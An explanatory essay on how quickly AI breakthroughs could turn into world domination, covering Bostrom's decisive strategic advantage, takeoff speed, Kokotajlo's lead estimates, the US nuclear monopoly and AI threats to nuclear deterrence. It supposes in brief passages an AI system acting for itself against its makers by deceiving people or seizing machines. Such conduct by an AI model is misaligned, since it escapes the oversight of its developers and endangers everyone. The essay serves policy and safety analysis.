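# Limiting how quickly an AI can turn a technological breakthrough into a decisive strategic advantage

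## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what lies between a breakthrough and dominance?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks what would happen if machines outperformed the best human experts at virtually every task. The statistician I. J. Good had already raised the underlying worry in 1965. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one until humans fell far behind. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from Good through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, to Bostrom.

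Since 2024 the idea has moved into policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both published essays urging the United States and its allities to reach very powerful AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that in the same year a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the commission all assume that a breakthrough would lead to dominance, but say little about the steps in between. A breakthrough here means a new capability that rivals do not yet have, either in AI itself or in a technology that AI has developed.

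### Bostrom's definition and the singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted from his book by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis. The ability to destroy the world is not enough. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones, and that the advantage needed changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses a weaker term, "major strategic advantage", for the position of an AI that could cause a catastrophe but could not rule afterwards.

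The most extreme thing the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might do with it is form what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom found a good singleton attractive because it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems, but he feared a bad one. A state that ruins itself today has neighbours that may take in its emigrants, overtake it, invade it or offer a better model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

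*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, divides Bostrom's argument into whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to use the advantage than a human group would. Pimpale prefers to include willingness in the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. By his definition, an actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. The ability criterion is useful because it is more concrete than "world domination". Including political will seems riskier, because an election can change a government's scruples without removing its arsenal.

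### Who could hold it

The literature repeatedly describes four kinds of actor that might hold a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system might act for itself, against its makers' wishes. A company might control the most capable system and use it before any government noticed or intervened. A government that already has an army and a tax base might control and use such a system. A bloc of states might hold the advantage jointly, as in the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes. Pimpale observes that even a treaty could give the advantage to the collective leadership of its member states, if it created a single international AI project and punished defectors hard enough.

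These actors start from very different positions. A company has no armed forces and works under the laws of a state that can seize its property. An AI system has no legal standing and must persuade or deceive people, or get control of machines. Grace notes that the group that controls a project may be much smaller or larger than the group that works on it, so the number of people who build a system is a poor guide to who would benefit. She also points out that very capable AI need not give anyone an advantage over everyone else. If a developer sells copies to thousands of customers with their own aims, AI may do most of the world's work while power stays roughly as dispersed as before.

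### From the laboratory to dominance

Suppose an AI system designs a sensor that can find submarines in the open ocean. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a surprise attack. A navy that could do so would have a power no navy has now, but how far would it still be from dominance?

The first step would be a laboratory result, in which the sensor detects a model hull in a tank or picks real submarines out of old recordings. AI shortens this step more directly than the later ones. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, argues that AI agents are worth setting to work on a research problem even when each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success, because attempts may become so cheap. Strategic advantage would then depend less on scarce experts and more on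 compute (the number of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done on them) and the energy to run it.

Building a working system is harder because the ocean has layers of warm and cold water, storms, shipping noise and whales, and a sensor that performs well off one coast in June may fail off another in January. Better software can reduce the number of sea trials, but trials in different seasons still have to wait for those seasons. Pimpale lists physical experiments among the things that raw intelligence may not replace, and warns that a novel weapon may not work when first tried outside the laboratory.

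The next step is production. Each sensor covers one patch of sea, so the navy needs thousands of them, along with vessels to carry them and factories to make both. How long this takes depends heavily on the technology. According to Pimpale, nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A breakthrough in hacking could therefore skip most of the production step, which might delay the submarine sensor for years.

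To use the sensor, the navy has to train crews and connect it to its weapons and chain of command. To disarm a rival, it must track every missile submarine at the same moment, since a single missed boat can still retaliate. It must also decide whether to reveal the sensor. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, and so can serve as threats, from those that work only in secret. The sensor fits neither category neatly, because announcing it would let its owner make demands but would also prompt the rival to start looking for a countermeasure.

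After a successful threat or attack, even one that sinks the rival's fleet, the leader must still take the final step of removing its rivals' power to reverse the result. Until then, the rival can build quieter submarines, move its missiles onto trucks, steal the design or find allies. Bostrom's 2005 paper describes how a leader might prevent this by using its technological superiority to stop others from catching up in the areas that matter for its security. In the example, the leader would need to place inspectors in the rival's shipyards and probably end the rival's independent AI research.

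### Lead, conversion time and the basic condition

Two lengths of time matter most here. The *lead* is the time until the nearest rival reaches the capability that the leader has now. The *conversion time* is the time from the breakthrough to a position that rivals can no longer reverse, which in the example runs from the laboratory result to the end of the last step. Rivals may also block an advantage without matching it, by a countermeasure, an alliance or sabotage, and the time they need for this is their response time. The basic condition is then:

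*An advantage becomes decisive only if conversion finishes before rivals catch up or respond.*

If the leader needs five years to turn the sensor into a decisive advantage and the nearest rival is two years behind, the rival will have the same sensor three years before the leader finishes. If the leader needs only eighteen months, a two-year lead is long enough, unless the rival can put its missiles on trucks within a year.

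The condition is a simplification made for this discussion, and neither Bostrom nor the other writers named above put it this way. It understates the danger by assuming that the leader stops advancing after the breakthrough. The leader may have a better sensor by the time the rival has built the old one. It also assumes that catching up removes the danger, which is not always true. If two navies can both find submarines, neither has a safe place for its missiles, and each may fear that the other will shoot first. The response time starts only when rivals learn that there is something to respond to, so secrecy gives the leader more time.

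With those cautions, the condition yields three ways of preventing a decisive advantage.

- **Lengthen conversion.** Governments could control a component that the sensor needs, or a legislature could insist on approving each stage of deployment.
- **Shorten the lead.** The leader could share the design or slow its own research, although slowing helps only if rivals do not slow down by as much.
- **Speed up the response.** Inspectors could give early warning, and states could prepare mobile missiles before anyone has a sensor that works.

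These can work against one another. Sharing the design shortens the lead, but it also gives more governments something to convert.

### Why takeoff speed seemed to settle the matter

For years the debate turned on a different quantity, the speed of *takeoff*: how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. His model, as *Superintelligence 6* from the same reading group presents it, is a ratio:

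rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected much more money and talent to go into this work once AI reached human level. Past a point he called crossover, the system itself would supply most of the effort, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Growth would be explosive if recalcitrance did not rise as quickly as optimisation power. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

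The argument is weakest for the period before crossover, when most improvement still comes from outside the system. *Superintelligence 6* identifies this as the most controversial point, and the economist Robin Hanson disputed it at length with Yudkowsky. A project would have to grow large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvements, and Bostrom gives no estimate of how it would reach that size.

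Takeoff speed matters for dominance because a faster takeoff turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability (on some agreed measure) doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. According to Grace's summary, the leading project in Bostrom's historical examples was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff of days would fit inside such a gap, so the first project could finish its takeoff before the second had begun.

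Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that in a takeoff lasting decades, competitors would have time to bring their own alternatives up to speed, and commercial developers would probably license copies to others, so power would remain spread among many actors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in a guest passage in Grace's summary that new technologies usually diffuse, because a small group with a technical edge still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. His later essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build. Somebody would therefore build slightly worse AI first, and it would transform the economy and the balance of military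 power before the better version appeared.

So fast takeoff came to mean one winner and slow takeoff many survivors. But writers define these speeds differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff of a few months "moderate", while Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it "fast". Pimpale, who thinks today's language models point to a takeoff of months to years, calls that "slow". Takeoff speed also measures only how quickly AI improves, whereas dominance also depends on how quickly anyone can turn better AI into sensors, factories and obedience, which could be slow even in a fast takeoff. Conversely, Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slow takeoff does not rule out a single winner.

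### Who expects it and who doubts it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect of the most advanced AI. Proponents of the dominance doctrine, who the paper says include Aschenbrenner and Amodei, expect automated AI research to give the leader a gap that nobody can close. They expect the leader then to use its AI to develop weapons and defences that remove the threat of retaliation, and finally to force other AI programmes to stop. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of only months could be decisive. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace, but expect humanity to lose control of the AI. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military means to overpower all the others.

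*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a temporary advantage in speed does not become permanent, because AI leads erode quickly, partly as gains in computational efficiency help others to follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would let the winner completely dominate the losers. If it would not, they add, losing is much less frightening, since the other nations could resist together and might eventually catch up.

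Mateusz distinguishes the claim that AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could achieve this in practice, soon enough to justify the effort. He doubts the second claim, arguing that being much more powerful has often not been enough. The United States failed to impose its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the few inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have kept outsiders away with stone-age technology. These cases are good evidence that a democracy would struggle to govern an unwilling population by means it finds morally acceptable. They are weaker evidence about an actor with fewer scruples, or one that wants only to disarm its rivals and close their laboratories. The North Sentinel example is also limited because nobody has had much to gain from conquering the island.

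## How long a lead would be enough, and what does history show?

The basic condition compares a leader's lead with its conversion time but gives no figure for either. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo estimated how long a lead a great power of the industrial era would have needed to conquer everyone else, then shortened that figure to suit an age of faster progress.

### Thirty years, divided by ten or a hundred

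Kokotajlo began with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 90 per cent. Kokotajlo applied the same scale to war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of around 1910. More generally, he claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. He pointed to warships, since iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and to aircraft, since a fighter could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He admits that these are an amateur's estimates, and nobody has calculated real ratings for states.

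He then borrowed a forecast from Christiano, who expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If thirty years of industrial-era progress were enough for conquest, the equivalent lead would be:

- 30 years / 10 = 3 years
- 30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, or a little under four months

To answer Christiano's point that a small group does less research than everyone else combined, Kokotajlo used a simple model in which each project has every public idea as well as its own secret ones. The public ideas cancel out when one project is compared with another:

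(public + leader's secrets) − (public + rival's secrets) = leader's secrets − rival's secrets

The leader therefore needs only to hoard more than the next project does, and to have enough money and secrecy for a few years. Kokotajlo thought both were realistic. For money, he pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose parent company was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. For secrecy, he pointed to the Soviet Union, which needed four more years to build a bomb even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project. He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over the world, even in a slow takeoff.

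Some of his arithmetic was imprecise. In his closing scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That would require progress 30 to 300 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, but at his own rates six months would equal 5 to 50 years.

### The flaw he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument, explaining in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

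Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 10 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rival will find those 30 ideas in 0.3 years, and the leader would need 300 ideas that the rival lacks to stay three years ahead. The 2019 essay assumed that a three-year lead, which is plausible at today's pace, would still be three years in a much faster world. Conquest would take thirty years at the old pace. A tenfold speed-up cuts that to three years, but it also cuts the lead from three years to 0.3, so the lead is still a tenth of the time the leader needs.

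Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same would happen if every project kept all its ideas secret. If the leader instead discovered only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and got the rest from public research, the effect would be like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them would still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds would shrink a lot.

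In his corrected version, he still claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. The remaining question is whether the leader could hold its lead for the few years that the takeoff lasts. The table lists his factors on each side, with the one he had missed at the bottom left.

| Shortens the lead | Lengthens the lead |
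|---|---|
| A project that does not sell its innovations earns less and may fall behind projects that do | Only the leader can use the innovations it hoards |
| Spying, hacking, leaks and staff who defect | Large companies can lobby for rules that keep competitors out |
| Leads in time shrink automatically as general progress speeds up | A known leader attracts talent and investment |
| | More users may bring more data and still more users |

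Before he added the last factor on the left, Kokotajlo thought the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink. Afterwards he concluded that a decisive advantage was unlikely to the extent that many projects shared the research. Concentrated research was an exception. He guessed that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant work at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain such an advantage. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. The revised argument is therefore much weaker for a typical leading laboratory than for a state, or for a project that already does a large share of the world's research.

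### Whether secrets leak faster too

A speed-up can still help the leader if its secrets last as long as they do now. Suppose a project can keep an idea to itself for two years before rivals steal or rediscover it. If research becomes ten times faster and secrets still last two years, the leader can hoard what would once have been twenty years' worth of ideas. If leaks and rediscovery also become ten times faster, secrets last only 0.2 years, and the hoard is worth two years of the old progress, exactly as before. In general:

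value of the lead in old years = speed-up × time that secrets last

At ten times the old pace, a leader would have to keep its secrets for three years to reach Kokotajlo's thirty.

Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spies would still be people who had to win trust and promotion inside an organisation. A company also has to guard only its own staff and computers for a few years, whereas Britain had to guard a whole economy for decades and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. But this covers only the human part of spying. AI might find weaknesses in a rival's computers or help a thief understand stolen code quickly. Rivals can also rediscover an idea on their own, and their research will be faster too.

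Current security does not favour the leader either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that stole a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) could gain in one operation what had taken the leader months or years of research, though it would still need the chips and skill to run and improve the model. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought slow leaks would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he did not know whether they would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

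### Fuel, coalitions and small steps

Readers of the 2019 essay also objected to the historical analogy, arguing that a German army moved from 1939 to 1910 would soon run out of fuel. Germany began the war without the reserves to finish it, and the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough petrol or good enough steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed and could then have rebuilt its supplies with captured industry. It is hard to say who is right about a hypothetical war, but the objection points to a gap in the Elo comparison. An army's rating holds only while it has the mines, refineries and trade that keep it moving. An AI project thirty years ahead in software would similarly depend on present-day chip factories and power stations.

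The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, which already controlled a large share of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world income, and would need to double in size about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo pointed out that conquerors such as Cortés began with very little and won anyway, but he didn't estimate how a smaller starting size changes the lead required.

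Rivals might also form a coalition that shares research among its members and keeps it from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes largely from a few talented people talking face to face. If progress depends more on compute, a coalition is easier, since governments can pool chips or refuse to sell them without persuading rival scientists to confide in each other. Kokotajlo added that a successful coalition would itself be a project and could gain a decisive strategic advantage for its members. That may be true, but a coalition of many states would have to satisfy all their governments before using its power, and its members have reason to watch one another.

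Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance in AI would be decisive. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level of capability that would let whoever reaches it dominate everyone below, even rivals only one level behind. If AI improves in small steps, there may be no such level. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that AI can quickly bring military dominance because military strength depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones. They also cite Brundage and Werner, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

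Small steps are a good reason to doubt that reaching some named milestone first would settle the contest, but a leader could still have a decisive lead by being many steps ahead. Fifteen steps amount to a lead of fifteen years if each takes a year, but only fifteen months if each takes a month. The paper also notes that AI systems that discover more efficient training methods could open large gaps, unless those discoveries also become harder to make.

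### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It had a weapon of unprecedented power, an economy the war had left intact, and a main rival that was still rebuilding. Yet it did not dominate the world, partly because it had so few bombs.

Published counts of the US nuclear stockpile differ. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the lower, official series. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for the monopoly years. The same higher figures appear in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament group CNDP that also covers the Soviet stockpile.

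| Year | US weapons (Department of Energy) | US weapons (CNDP) | Soviet weapons (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |

On either count, the United States had at most 32 bombs two years into its monopoly. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that military planners thought it would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and for a time engineers feared they would have to shut down at least part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium. President Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until 1947.

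Delivery was another limit. The bomb was so large and heavy that only the B-29 could carry it, and each plane could carry only one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* explains that even the B-29s needed special modifications and specially trained crews. The government was also cutting military spending. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), an article on the early nuclear air force, puts the planned budget for 1946 at $49 billion, down from $70 billion, and planned spending for the year after at only $15 billion. It adds that some new jet bombers cost more than ten times as much as their wartime predecessors.

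Few people outside the government knew any of this. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) excerpts a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had led the drafting of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. He complained that only a handful of officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy helped hide a weak arsenal from Moscow, but it also prevented Congress and the public from judging what the monopoly was worth.

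The United States did try to turn its monopoly into a lasting settlement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and inspectors would look for violations. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and would not give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. *Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, covers these talks through September 1947.

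The order of the steps would have determined what each side was left with if the agreement had failed halfway. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it had any assurance that nobody was secretly building others. In either case, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

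Others proposed force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before that country could become a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the following years for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Neither proposal became policy. An attack with a few dozen bombs would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union, and the Red Army could have responded by advancing into western Europe. Many Americans would also have regarded an unprovoked nuclear attack as a crime, and the US Army was sending its soldiers home.

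The United States had a lead of four years, but its conversion time was longer. Its stockpile did not pass the planners' figure of 400 until 1951, by either count, and by then the Soviet Union had about 25 bombs. The figure of 400 is somewhat suspect, however, because Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that such requirements were always arbitrary, whether large or small. Norris also notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every later American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, so the United States could never sustain its superiority or exploit it.

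Some of the delay was a choice. The official count rose from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949, which suggests that a government bent on conquest could have built them sooner. The monopoly therefore shows that a revolutionary weapon does not bring dominance by itself, but a more determined government might have succeeded in the same four years. The monopoly also does not refute Kokotajlo's estimate, because four years is far short of thirty.

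### How often one advance leaps ahead of the trend

The bomb was an extreme case, and one example cannot show how often such leaps occur. The research group AI Impacts looked for others in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which measures each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. The researchers called a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. They called a leap robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

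They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, bridges and chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one leap of ten years or more. Altogether 63 events caused such leaps, but only ten caused leaps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
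- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

About 32 per cent of the trends had a large, robust leap. Such leaps occurred on average about once per thousand years in a given trend, but accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a fair estimate, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain leaps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and less detailed count, classes 12 of 50 technologies as "big" discontinuities. Its author assumed that a third of those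 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent.

Whether a breakthrough counts as a leap also depends on what is measured. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, a leap equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear leap in explosive power per dollar, though its cost data were weak. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements there. Grace likewise found far more leaps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures of performance. An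 AI breakthrough could therefore be a large leap on one test but change the balance of power much less.

A leap ahead of the trend also does not guarantee a lasting lead over a rival. The atomic bomb was 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, but the American lead lasted four years. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, which was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. The United States launched its first that same year. The Paris Gun fired shells some 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, its barrel wore out quickly and Germany lost the war. The survey can help estimate how often technologies advance abruptly, but it does not measure how long their inventors stayed ahead.

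Fifteen of the trends in Grace's survey had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a leap. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, an abrupt advance may be the start of faster progress, and a rival that has just fallen behind should expect the technology to keep improving quickly. The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no leaps of ten years or more, but two trends are too few to settle much, and the data for both end by 2018.

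Grace also argues that someone watching earlier trends could have predicted the 1957 leap in speed, because rockets had been gaining speed more quickly than aircraft and a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. There was much less warning of nuclear weapons, because most physicists did not think them possible only a few years before the first bombs.

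## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence before rivals respond?

Since the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly, the main military obstacle to dominance has been the *second strike*, meaning nuclear retaliation by a country that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. If enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities, attacking first is suicidal. The same threat limits what a stronger state can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave two examples in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic weight of North Korea. Yet the United States cannot force Russia or North Korea to give way on matters such as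 territory or the government's survival, because either might risk nuclear war rather than concede.

A state with a large lead in AI would therefore have to remove its rivals' ability to launch a second strike or accept the same limits. It could try to destroy every weapon before launch, cut the links between leaders and launchers, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. The difficulty depends on the rival's nuclear forces. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also have missiles on mobile trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

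*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the cost of destroying nuclear weapons has protected them more than physical limits have. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, which would let the leader in AI afford a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold.

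### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single undetected submarine could retaliate with as many as 200 warheads.

AI would help most with analysis. It could combine sonar with readings of the small magnetic disturbance around a steel hull and satellite radar images of a submarine's surface wake. Pimpale would add satellites that scan the sea with lasers, which can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres but only in clear weather. Satellites catch only glimpses, and he accepts that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot operate for long. Some would have to work in waters where the rival could sabotage them, and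 the rival could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

A forecast like that depends on how fast the science moves. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. The arithmetic is simple:

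10 years × 10 = 100 years of progress at the old rate

The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. According to OpenAI's *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. By the paper's estimate, sensing would have reached the level planners had expected in 2130 by 2040, before the twelfth submarine had made its first deployment. That level is fifty years beyond what the navy had expected when the class retires.

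The tenfold speed-up is an assumption with little evidence behind it. *Preserving security*, which shares an author with the OpenAI paper, gives some encouraging examples. In a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, nobody would have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. But these are problems a computer can work on by itself, whereas a submarine sensor has to work in the sea. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science in general. They also mention an AI-aided search for materials that would make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but report no confirmed breakthrough.

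Faster science would also shorten only part of the programme. Suppose a sensor network needs four years of design and six years of manufacture, sea trials and crew training. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. Even if design took no time, the remaining work would take six years. The rival could also adapt. A navy cannot replace a submarine quickly, but it can change patrol routes and add decoys while its existing submarines are still in service.

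### Finding launchers on the road

AI could help more with finding mobile launchers, because analysis is already the main bottleneck. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably holds more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. It also has pictures of the launchers, since China parades them through Beijing. Software trained on this material could narrow down where each launcher might be. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher could be hiding, so a smaller area would take fewer warheads.

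Much of this would require no new factories, and outsiders might not notice it. A rival can see another country launch satellites or deploy large numbers of drones at sea, but it may never learn that an intelligence agency has become better at analyzing images it already had. Secrecy could therefore delay a rival's response more easily here than on any other military route.

The countermeasures are at least cheap. A country far behind in AI can still hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive the real ones faster or, in a crisis, shoot down the satellites. Moving launchers at night or under cloud would help less against radar satellites, which can image the ground through both, but an attacker would need a large constellation of them to watch continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a system in 2028, according to Pimpale.

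### Shooting down what is left

An attacker with a good missile defence could intercept the few weapons its attack failed to destroy. A defence of the United States would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

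AI could improve missile-defence tracking software and help design lighter interceptors. Recognising decoys is harder because it requires reliable data on what rivals' decoys look like, which rivals can hide or falsify in their missile tests.

Pimpale's case depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, the price of stopping one more missile divided by the price of building it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the ratio is 10 and defence is hopelessly expensive. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would be 0.1 and defence would be much cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the two prices equal. The defender would still need more than one interceptor for each missile if some missed or chased decoys.

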